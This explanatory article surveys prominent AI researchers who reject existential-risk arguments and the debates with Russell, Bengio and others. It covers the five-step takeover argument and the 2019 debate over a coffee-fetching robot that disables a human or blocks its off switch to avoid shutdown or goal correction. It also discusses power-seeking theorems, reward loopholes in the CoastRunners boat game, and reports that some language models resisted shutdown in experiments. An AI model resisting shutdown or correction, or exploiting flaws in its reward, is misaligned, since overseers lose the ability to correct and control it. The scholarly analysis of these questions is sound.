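# Prominent machine learning researchers unpersuaded by AI existential risk arguments, and the attempts to persuade them

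## The skeptics, the claim they reject and the terms of the dispute

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects. Leading AI researchers, including the few who founded the modern field, disagree about whether to take that possibility seriously. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could end humanity. LeCun isn't worried about this "at all", Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

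LeCun has had ample opportunity to hear the case for existential risk, since Hinton taught him and the two have been friends for decades. Andrew Ng, the other best-known skeptic, sought it out. He wrote in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, from December 2023, that he had spoken with many of the leading people who worry about extinction and still saw no "plausible path" to it. A "skeptic" here is a researcher who knows the argument and rejects it, as LeCun and Ng do. A "converted researcher" is one who, like Hinton and Bengio, came to take the risk seriously after a long career in AI.

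### The argument in five steps

AI might kill everyone by two rather different routes, which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. People could misuse it, for instance to make a biological weapon. Or AI systems could themselves pursue goals that conflict with human survival. The skeptics' quarrel is mostly with the idea of AI pursuing its own goals, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the argument into six premises, and Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, into four. Put in five steps, it goes like this:

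1. People will build AI that matches or beats the best humans at the tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion. Many versions go further and expect superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task.
2. Some of these systems will be agents. They will make plans and carry them out in pursuit of goals, and companies will have strong incentives to build them that way.
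3. The goals of some agents will differ from what people intended. Alignment is the work of making a system's goals and behavior match those intentions, and it may be much harder than building a system that merely looks safe.
4. Misaligned agents will resist correction and try to gain power, because losing power would get in the way of their goals.
5. They will succeed, and humans won't be able to undo it. Humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

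Most of the theory concerns steps 3 and 4. Step 3 relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal, so making it smarter doesn't by itself make it kind. In practice, designers also often fail to write down what they want. Hadshar gives the example of an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to earn the most points by going round in a circle, crashing and setting itself on fire, and never finishing the race.

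Step 4 relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. The stock example is a robot that can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off. Carlsmith thinks this separates the worry from ordinary industrial accidents such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

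The five steps don't require an AI to be conscious or to hate anybody. They also don't strictly require an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses humans. Some versions of the argument rely heavily on this idea, though Carlsmith relies on it less.

Each step of the argument depends on the ones before it, so anyone who assigns probabilities has to multiply them, and moderate doubts about several steps can make the conclusion unlikely. Carlsmith ended with roughly a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, called the figure highly unstable, and in May 2022 raised it to above 10%. Hadshar's review found the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". Systems that exploit badly written goals were common, but in 2023 there was no public example of an AI seeking power because its goals were misaligned. None of the six researchers Hadshar interviewed for the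 review were skeptics, yet most considered the evidence on this point somewhat speculative. Skeptics at that time could point to a real gap in the evidence, but, as Hadshar also concluded, it didn't justify confidence that the risk was zero.

### Where each skeptic leaves the argument

Yann LeCun is a professor at New York University and was for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's parent company. He now chairs AMI Labs, a start-up that has raised over $1 billion. He accepts step 1. *Is AI a danger to humanity or our salvation?* (Lambert, 2023) quotes him as having "no doubt that superhuman AI systems will eventually exist". He doesn't expect them to come from large language models, the neural networks that learn to predict text and underlie chatbots and most current AI agents. Brown University (2026) reported a talk in which he dismissed the industry's bet on them as "complete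 BS". He wants machines with a world model, an internal representation of how their surroundings behave, which they can use to predict the results of their actions.

LeCun accepts step 2 as well. His proposed design, objective-driven AI, is deliberately an agent that plans actions to satisfy built-in objectives and safety constraints. He disagrees with Hinton and Bengio at step 3, because he thinks engineers can write objectives that keep such a machine safe. Bengio told Lambert that the whole experience of deep learning, the neural-network method that made all three men famous, suggests otherwise. He said it is very hard to write a reward that does exactly what you want, and the agent "finds loopholes". The burning boat is a small example of this. But a boat in a video game is very different from a machine with explicit safety constraints, and nobody has built a superhuman system of LeCun's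 kind, so neither man can point to a decisive test.

Andrew Ng taught AI at Stanford, helped start the research group Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera, and was later chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In 2015 he doubted step 1 because he thought the dangerous kind of AI might be hundreds of years away. In his 2023 Senate statement, he instead disputed steps 3 and 5. He argued that current systems already know that people want them to obey the law, that other AI systems would help stop a rogue one, and that killing every human is very hard.

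Ng also thinks large companies play up the danger to win rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. This is an accusation of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. On this view, the rules would hurt the makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, among others. Even if Ng is right about the companies' motives, the five steps could still be sound, because a company can profit from a true warning.

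Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist and professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research center in New Mexico that studies complex systems. She rejects step 3 because she expects good behavior to come with intelligence, whereas LeCun expects engineers to build it in. In a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, she called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She also said she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone, which more or less denies the orthogonality thesis.

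Michael I. Jordan, professor emeritus at the University of California, Berkeley, is a pioneer of machine learning whom the journal *Science* once called the most influential computer scientist. He barely accepts step 1. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and criticized Hinton's particular reason for expecting it. According to Jordan, Hinton believes that we know how the brain works, that we can copy it in silicon, and that many copies pooling what they learn would improve exponentially. Jordan finds none of this credible. But someone could agree with him about the brain and still expect very capable AI to be developed in another way.

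Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist from outside machine learning proper. He is professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, and he founded a machine learning company that Uber bought. He follows the argument further than the other four skeptics, disagreeing at step 5, though he also doubts that machines will try to take over any time soon.

### Far off, controllable, or a distraction

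The five skeptics draw on three separate claims. Ng said in 2015 that dangerous AI is far off, and Jordan makes a stronger version of that claim. LeCun says it will come and people will be able to control it. Other critics say the topic distracts from harms AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell), a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, complained in 2023 that Hinton was "skipping over all of those things", as O'Brien (2023) reported in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*.

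The claims are easy to confuse, partly because many people hold more than one. Melanie Mitchell thinks that extinction is unlikely and that talk of it takes attention from more important things. LeCun is confident that AI can be controlled, and he also thinks superintelligence may be far off. Asked about its arrival in February 2026, he answered "Possibly not in mine", meaning his lifetime, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026).

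But they have different cruxes, questions whose answers would change their view of the main dispute. Fast progress in AI ought to change the mind of someone who thinks the danger is centuries away. It needn't change LeCun's much, because his confidence rests on how people will design the machines. Evidence that well-designed constraints fail should trouble him. Neither sort of evidence bears on the complaint about distraction, which is about where attention and money go. Swoboda and colleagues examined one version of that complaint, that talk of extinction drives hype and investment, and found no evidence for it. They thought the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm more simply. Even if the complaint were right, it would show only that people should talk less about extinction, not that extinction couldn't happen.

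Marcus only partly fits this description. He thinks superintelligence will presumably arrive. He has little of LeCun's faith that the industry will keep its products under control, and he told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that AI needs a national or international agency to govern it. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he complains that constant talk of doom has made things worse, chiefly by making the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, but he also wants people to take AI risk seriously. His main objection is that nobody has explained how superintelligent machines that wanted humans gone would manage to kill every one of them.

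This is a fair demand to make of anyone who predicts extinction, but it does less to undermine the broader claim of existential risk. Carlsmith's argument ends in permanent disempowerment, which doesn't require that everyone die. On the usual definition, it would still be an existential catastrophe if humans survived but had no say over their future. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to restrict the term to extinction, because that is what most of the public argument is about. People often talk past each other because of this ambiguity.

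### From Mars to the resignation post

The skeptics' most famous line comes from a 2015 interview with Ng, which survives as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Mars might have that problem one day, perhaps hundreds of years from now, but work on it today would be unproductive. Ng granted that the danger might come but denied that anyone could usefully prepare for it so early. His argument assumes that the danger is remote and that a remedy wouldn't take very long to find. Fortune (2016) reported that he repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, where he said he had no objection to committees on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it".

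Hinton and Bengio were then not so far from Ng on timing. Hinton suggested in 2015 that AI wouldn't match the brain until at least 2070, and Bengio told a TED audience in 2017 to "set aside your fears". When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Bengio had expected it to be decades before machines could hold a humanlike conversation. Lambert pointed out to him that his old arguments sounded like LeCun's, and Bengio agreed: "I used to say the same thing." Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 so that he could speak freely.

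By their own accounts, a surprise about step 1 did more to convert both men than any new argument about steps 3 to 5, though people aren't always good judges of why they changed their minds. Hinton had already remarked in 2015 that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, so he didn't need persuading of the later steps. He told Lambert that the speed was new: "It's become urgent." LeCun watched the same chatbots arrive and didn't draw that conclusion from them.

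On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement made it hard to call the worry a fringe view, but it gave no mechanism or probability for extinction. Ng complained to a Senate forum that its comparison with nuclear weapons came without any credible argument. Bengio submitted his own warning to the same forum on December 6, 2023.

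By late 2026 the dispute had reached the general public. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned with a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". It drew over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, without specifying a period. Within four weeks Marcus, Ng, LeCun and Jordan had all said publicly that they still didn't believe the extinction warnings. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Ng describing them as "much more science fiction than science".

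## The 2019 written exchange on whether machines would resist being switched off

On September 26, 2019, LeCun, then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short article on Scientific American's blog network. LeCun posted it on Facebook, where it started an argument in the comments. The textbook author Stuart Russell told LeCun that he had missed a point of simple mathematics, and Bengio stepped in to mediate. Ben Pace saved the thread as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, and two weeks later The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) brought it to more readers. In the thread, LeCun answers the central argument for existential risk point by point, to people who know it well.

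### Intelligence without ambition

LeCun and Zador argued that people "conflate intelligence with the drive to achieve dominance" because humans descend from violent primates, among whom intelligence helped individuals rise in rank and have more offspring. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, and said it doesn't by itself produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Their examples were orangutans, which are clever but live largely alone, and female Asian elephants, which cooperate without a clear hierarchy. They thought dominance-seeking had more to do with testosterone than with brains. They also argued that animals have a survival instinct because of natural selection, which AI never went through. LeCun and Zador did expect people to make weapons of AI and many workers to lose their jobs to it, and they found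 these prospects more worrying than a robot takeover.

Both sides accept much of this, since it comes close to the orthogonality thesis. The weak step is inferring that a machine that didn't evolve won't try to survive because animals got their survival instinct from evolution, which may not be the only source of self-preservation.

### The coffee robot

A commenter named Elliot Olds told LeCun that people who worry about AI don't base their argument on AI having instincts. Olds argued that an AI whose goal was to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because shutdown would stop it making money. He added that he had never seen LeCun address this directly.

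Olds was describing instrumental convergence, which Stephen Omohundro had set out in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. An agent picks the actions that it expects to serve its goal best, and it can't pursue that goal while switched off. It also serves its current goal better if nobody changes that goal. If someone makes a paperclip-making machine oppose paperclips, for example, there will be fewer paperclips. Money, computing power and information help with nearly any goal, and humans, who control the off switch, may be obstacles. The argument requires an agent that plans single-mindedly and has a goal containing nothing that counts against protecting itself at human expense.

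Russell modeled the coffee-fetching robot with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between situations and tries to collect as much reward as it can. The robot's only reward comes from the coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. Russell wrote that the robot "will necessarily press that button" and thought nobody could rebut this because it was just mathematics.

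Suppose, for illustration, that the coffee is worth 1 and the human switches the robot off with probability 0.01. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. If it disables the human, it gets 1. The gain is only 0.01, but because nothing else counts in the robot's reward, disabling the human is the better choice. With a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown, the gain would be smaller but still positive.

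Now suppose the designers subtract a penalty for harming the human. Any penalty above 0.01 makes the robot leave the human alone. But perhaps the robot can also block the switch, which hurts nobody and so costs nothing. With penalties of 0.02, the scores are:

| What the robot does | No penalty | Penalty for harming the human | Penalties for harming the human and for blocking the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
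| Leaves human and switch alone | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Disables the human | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Blocks the switch | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

Most of the dispute concerns the middle column of penalties. LeCun is right that a simple extra term prevents the murder, but Russell is right that the robot still does best by making sure nobody can turn it off. The designers can penalize that too, as in the last column, and the toy robot then does neither. But a real machine might have other ways to avoid shutdown, such as talking the human out of shutting it down or starting a copy of itself elsewhere. Each penalty must also exceed the probability of shutdown multiplied by the value of the goal. If the coffee were worth 1,000 on the same scale, a penalty of 0.02 would be too small, and the designers would need one above 10.

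Russell's example refutes the article's inference from evolution. His robot protects itself even though it has no survival instinct and nobody gave it a drive to dominate. But the example can't show how many ways of protecting itself a real machine would have, or how many of them its designers would miss.

### LeCun's five safeguards

Bengio asked LeCun for his response. LeCun had met the coffee robot before. Russell had told the magazine *Vanity Fair* that people had explained the point to LeCun "in very simple terms", and LeCun felt that Russell had called him stupid. He replied that he understood the argument perfectly well. He thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He gave five answers:

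1. Once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself, and you can turn it off.
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms.
3. Only someone rather incompetent would leave out a way of adding new terms later, when unforeseen bad behavior appears. Education and laws do this for humans.
4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and its size and needs leave it open to attack. A virus is far less intelligent than you are and can still kill you.
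5. A second machine, built only to neutralize an evil superintelligent one, "will win every time" given similar computing resources, because specialized machines always beat general ones.

The answer about safeguard terms is the best of these, and the arithmetic supports it. The others vary in quality. The robot has no use for survival after the coffee arrives, but the human in Russell's example might reach for the switch before then, and a machine that runs a power grid never finishes its job.

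Before designers could rely on adding forgotten terms to a robot's objective later, they would have to deal with its incentive to resist correction, which is the same as its incentive to resist shutdown. If there is a 0.01 chance that the human will change the robot's goal from coffee to tea, a robot that values only coffee can expect a value of 0.99 if it allows this and 1 if it prevents it.

Physical limits and guard machines affect only whether a machine that resisted would succeed. LeCun gave no argument for his rule that specialists always beat generalists, and a guard machine needs a sound objective of its own. He later suggested that powerful AI systems could set the objectives for other AI systems, as in a generative adversarial network, where one neural network judges what another produces. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that a network trained against a fixed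 judge usually collapses into producing one kind of output. This is the same difficulty as with the unpenalized switch, since a strong optimizer finds whatever the judge lets through.

Zador instead objected to the word "optimal". He argued that attacking humans is risky for a robot that isn't omnipotent, because the humans or their protector robots might retaliate. The calculation supports his argument, since the robot does better to leave the human alone if attacking carries more than a 1% chance of losing the coffee. An omnipotent robot, he added, would have endless gentler options, such as "an impenetrable forcefield around the off switch".

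Russell answered that Zador had changed the problem, and compared this to denying that 2 + 2 is 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. He added that he was trying to avoid, among other things, a robot nobody can ever switch off. Zador's forcefield, the bottom row of the table, spares the human's life but leaves the human without control.

Zador tried again, comparing the killer robot to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which he wrote is correct but not a natural or likely answer. How natural a solution is wouldn't matter for a perfect maximizer, which takes whatever scores highest, but it could matter a great deal for systems that learn by training, because they may find some solutions far more easily than others.

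### Facebook's own wrong objective

LeCun compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people. He agreed that they would, but saw no reason anyone would leave out the brakes. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, agreed that alignment was a research challenge and asked why anyone would build machines that weren't aligned with human values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell replied. He explained that engineers normally treat the objective as fixed and known, then build a machine to maximize it. One of his examples was social media software that maximizes clicks.

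LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell welcomed this, writing that Facebook had stopped "Because it was the wrong objective function." He argued that the platform wasn't very intelligent but was powerful, since it reached billions of people for hours every day, and that its engineers had still given it the wrong goal. LeCun found the story "unremarkable", since people correct bad side effects when they appear.

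Russell is right that ordinary competence isn't enough to choose good objectives, since Facebook's engineers were neither unbelievably stupid nor incompetent. But Facebook did change the objective, and its ranking software had no means of preventing the change. The episode is good evidence that people choose bad goals, but it is no evidence that machines will resist correction. Although Russell thought the company's pursuit of profit made the platform impossible to switch off, that resistance would come from people.

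LeCun also claimed that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell asked whether anyone had explicitly designed climate change, which many people regard as at least close to an existential threat. The claim also conflicts with what LeCun had written earlier in the thread. He had called society's occasional failures to control corporations and governments a more immediate existential threat than AI, though nobody designed those failures to end humanity.

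### How much risk is left

Bengio, who became far more alarmed some years later, thought the disagreement came down to whether people could handle misaligned goals. He expected they probably would, but didn't think anyone could be certain. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were perhaps "satisfied with a 99.9% probability" of fixing the problem, while Russell wasn't willing to take the remaining risk.

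If this were the whole disagreement, further argument about robots would be irrelevant. A 0.1% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about eight million expected deaths, so someone as confident as Bengio took LeCun to be could still want a lot of work on safety. But the 0.1% figure was Bengio's, and LeCun didn't take it up in his reply, which was about laws and whether guard machines are more like soldiers or police.

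LeCun later gave his own, more useful account of the disagreement. He thought he and Russell could agree that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be changeable, that people must change them when bad effects emerge, and that small adjustments should be easy to train. He wrote that they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective that was "(somehow) un-modifiable".

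The disagreement is about that "somehow". Russell had already explained it: the machine protects its objective because it would not get the coffee if the objective changed. LeCun had identified the crux, but he treated unmodifiable objectives as a strange engineering failure, whereas Russell expected them from a capable machine with a fixed goal.

LeCun also thought the discussion was premature. He argued that no AI system in 2019 was really autonomous, and that until someone could see a path to one, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". The Next Web paired this with a remark by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who compared such worries to people in the fourteenth century fretting about traffic accidents when they needed better hygiene. Russell replied that you don't have to know how a future system will work to see the problem with making it ever better at pursuing a fixed objective.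 In his last comment, Bengio said that more powerful agents can more easily exploit flaws in their goals, and that those flaws do more harm, so there may not be much time to react.

### What the theorems added

Alex Turner, then at Oregon State University, was trying to prove that instrumental convergence exists when the thread appeared. More than a year later, he reviewed it for the online forum LessWrong. He found the debate confused and didn't think people had significantly changed their minds. He often agreed with Russell and Bengio, but he thought the article raised a good question. If people choose the machine's objective, why must it be one that rewards seeking power? He thought everyone had missed the formal point that whether seeking power helps a machine achieve its objective depends on the environment and on which objectives the machine might have. Once you specify both, you can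 ask how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) worked this out in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their simplest example, an agent can shut down for good, go left or go right. Its long-run average reward depends on which of four places it ends up staying in: the shutdown state, one on the left or two on the right. Suppose we don't know which place has the most reward. If a set of rewards makes shutdown best, swapping the shutdown reward with that of another place makes staying on best. So at least half of the ways of shuffling the rewards favor avoiding shutdown.

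Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised the minimum share of reward functions that favor avoiding shutdown to three quarters, because shutdown is only one of the four places where the highest reward could fall. They suggested that in the video game Pac-Man, where a living player has thousands of options and a dead one has none, perhaps one reward function in a million favors dying immediately.

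Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. If every place carries a random reward between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state that gives the agent a choice of two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The tendency to seek power comes from the layout of the environment and doesn't require testosterone.

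Turner and colleagues cautioned that their theorems cover only perfect decision-makers in finite environments they can observe completely. They also noted that real designers don't pick rewards at random, and that the paper doesn't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. The 2022 sequel drops the need for perfect decisions and full observation. Its results depend on whether changing the system's goal readily redirects its behavior.

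Turner later raised a deeper problem in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Training by reward strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, which doesn't generally produce a system that aims at reward. If it did, he argued, people's capacity to learn could force them to become drug addicts. So a robot that earned points for coffee in training may not be the relentless maximizer of Russell's example. This partly helps LeCun, but it also means that a penalty in the training reward may not become something the robot avoids for its own sake. His planned architecture, in which the machine consults built-in objectives whenever it acts, is partly meant to avoid this problem.

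The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the theorems fall far short of showing a risk of catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An existential threat requires agents that want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

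He also objects to counting reward functions. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. By the same counting, most reward functions now favor going to Dreamland. If agents would go there, engineers have an easy way to retire dangerous machines. If they wouldn't, because a clever agent would realize that Dreamland amounts to shutdown, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents do.

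Dreamland seriously weakens the counting argument but not the coffee robot example, because Russell starts with a single goal instead of counting possible ones, and Dreamland has no coffee. The bank robbery is closer to LeCun's original reply that an agent with enough other values won't do something terrible for a small gain. In the thread, the AI safety advocate Richard Mallah had objected that there were "too many caveats to explicitly add each" to an objective. Thorstad thinks language models have weakened this objection by learning the caveats from human writing. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, it refused. A sensible answer in conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do with real power, but it shows that engineers no longer have to write out every caveat.

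Later theorems dealt with shutdown more directly. Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that an agent that has certain consistent preferences, and does not object to tampering with the off button in itself, will try to prevent shutdown whenever it prefers the results of staying on. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar showed in 2023 that if every goal that fits an agent's training is equally likely, the agent is very likely to avoid shutdown in some unfamiliar situations. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds it implausible that these goals are equally likely, because lessons can carry over to unfamiliar cases. For example, someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will also know not to steal an unattended albino snake.

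He replies to Thornley that a request to shut down gives the agent new information. Suppose the coffee robot cares about harm as well as coffee. Carrying on is worth 1 if all is well and −10 if the robot is about to scald a child, and being off is worth 0. If the robot puts the chance of scalding at one in a thousand, carrying on is worth about 0.99. Then someone shouts at it to stop. If it now puts the chance at one half, carrying on is worth −4.5, and the robot prefers to be off. Russell helped to develop this approach, in which the machine is uncertain about what people want and learns from their attempts to stop it. The approach relies on the robot caring about the child and taking the shout seriously, which is what alignment has to secure. By 2026 researchers had found that some language models resisted shutdown in some experiments. Thorstad accepts this but considers the evidence much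 too limited to support conclusions about catastrophe.

Tarsney (2025) reaches an intermediate conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He proves, for a much wider class of goals and situations, that an agent with unknown goals is at least as likely to choose an option that widens the range of outcomes it can bring about. But many options can't be ranked this way. An agent that likes nearly every outcome wants the power to rule out a few disasters, while an agent that dislikes nearly every outcome wants the power to make its few favorites more likely. Without knowing which kind of agent it is, you can't tell which option it will choose.

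The prediction is much firmer when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost anything is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict rather little in a world of many rivals, where grabbing power is dangerous. This makes LeCun's answers about physical limits and guard machines more important, though he barely defended them in 2019. If those answers are right, no machine will have a good chance of near-absolute power, but the coffee calculation can't establish whether they are right.

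## Different ideas of what intelligence is and how it will be built

Russell's coffee robot is intelligent in the sense that it is very good at achieving its goals. LeCun instead thinks of intelligence as a collection of specialized abilities, Melanie Mitchell as humanlike understanding, and Jordan as something that belongs partly to whole societies. Some of these differences are only about words, but others lead to quite different expectations of what AI will do.

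### Four ideas of intelligence

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, collects rival definitions of intelligence. The one closest to the takeover argument comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". If a machine is far more intelligent than people in this sense, and its goals conflict with theirs, it will probably win. Russell reasons about machines this way, and so does Bengio when he warns about AI agents.

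But Bengio signed a 2025 definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that leaves goals out. It requires an AI to match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Gary Marcus signed it too, though he and Bengio disagree about the risk of extinction from AI, so a shared definition isn't enough to settle the dispute.

LeCun objects to the word "general". He and his co-authors argue that evolution made humans good at the few things that helped them survive, and that people feel general only because they can't see their own blind spots. They say that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, isn't objectively good at chess, because it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays far better. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method works best on every problem. Demis Hassabis, the head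 of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. LeCun's side answered that real brains never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They are right about the sliver, but it has little to do with takeover, because most possible problems are patternless and nobody needs to solve them to seize power. Seizing power takes skills humans already have, such as engineering and persuasion. In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose the goal of a system that can learn to beat humans at any task humans can do. Step 1 of the argument requires nothing more than that, and LeCun accepts the step, so up to this point the disagreement over "general" is about wording.

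The disagreement is about more than words when Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues predict that specialized systems will outperform general ones. They expect an AI that only folds proteins to do it better than one that also folds laundry, and they want people to engineer the coordination between such systems. If they are right, no single machine would have every skill a takeover needs, and the guard machines LeCun proposed in 2019 would be more likely to work. But something has to coordinate the specialists, and if it could call on the best ones in hacking, biology and persuasion, it would have all the skills it needed. The paper also allows that a generalist might keep up by developing specialized parts inside itself.

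For Melanie Mitchell, intelligence involves understanding, including common sense and humanlike concepts. A system can do very well on tests without much of either, so superintelligence seems further away than the scores suggest. *Munk Debate on AI* quotes her warning against "unfounded speculations of emerging superintelligent AI". She also expects a superintelligent system to care about human values, because a machine that really understood a request for coffee would know, as the coffee robot does not, that nobody wanted it to kill for the coffee. The weak point is the move from understanding to caring, since a con artist can understand his victims very well without caring about them. If she is right, machines should become more considerate as they become more capable, without much special effort, which Russell does not expect.

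Jordan thinks much of intelligence lies outside any single mind, in markets and other institutions. A market can feed a city, for example, even though nobody plans the city's food supply. On this view, it makes little sense to imagine one machine outthinking humanity, and a badly designed system of people and machines is the more realistic danger. If he is right, a sudden takeover by a lone AI is less likely. But his view is a weaker argument against a gradual loss of control, since people also find markets and corporations hard to switch off, and many copies of an AI trading and cooperating would themselves be a social system.

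### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun also thinks the industry is building the wrong kind of machine. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that intelligence requires an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning, and that language models have these only in a primitive form, if at all. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* gives his best-known argument, which compares a model's training text with what a small child sees:

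- A large model learns from about 10¹³ tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At two bytes each, that makes 2 × 10¹³ bytes, and reading it all for eight hours a day would take a person about 170,000 years.
- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerve carries 20 million bytes a second, the child has taken in 16,000 × 3,600 × 20 million bytes, or about 10¹⁵.

So the child has received about fifty times as much data as the model. LeCun concludes that most of what people know comes from observing the world and acting in it, and that no system can learn how the world works from text alone.

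The numbers are less certain than they look. The *Highlights* post cites another estimate that puts the two eyes together at only about 2 million bytes a second, and a public collection of text with 30 trillion tokens. With those figures, the child's lead shrinks to a factor of about two. The post also argues that the visual stream probably contains orders of magnitude less information than the raw count, since most of what a child sees is much like what it saw a moment before, whereas people wrote text down because they thought it worth recording. Children born blind get none of the visual data but still grow up intelligent, although LeCun says that touch carries about as much.

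His everyday examples are more convincing than the byte count. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, and a ten-year-old can clear the table after being shown once, while models that could pass the bar exam could do neither. These examples are good evidence that text leaves out a lot about the physical world, but weaker evidence that models trained on text aren't dangerous. Models can learn programming and persuasion rather well from text, and they might be good at both without being able to do physical tasks.

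LeCun also argues mathematically that language models are likely to fail at long answers, because they write one token at a time and each token may lead away from any sensible answer. In slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) gave the chance of a correct answer as (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the chance of an error at each token and n is the number of tokens. If e is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer almost never. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that no later token can repair an earlier one. LeCun admitted to Fridman that independence was "a very strong assumption". Models that check and revise their work don't satisfy that assumption, and they now write long programs that run.

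Part of this forecast has become hard to test. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discussed systems that produce many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best. LeCun doesn't count these as pure language models. If laboratories reach human-level AI by adding search and memory to a language model, LeCun and the laboratories could each claim to have been right about language models, and the question about risk would be the same.

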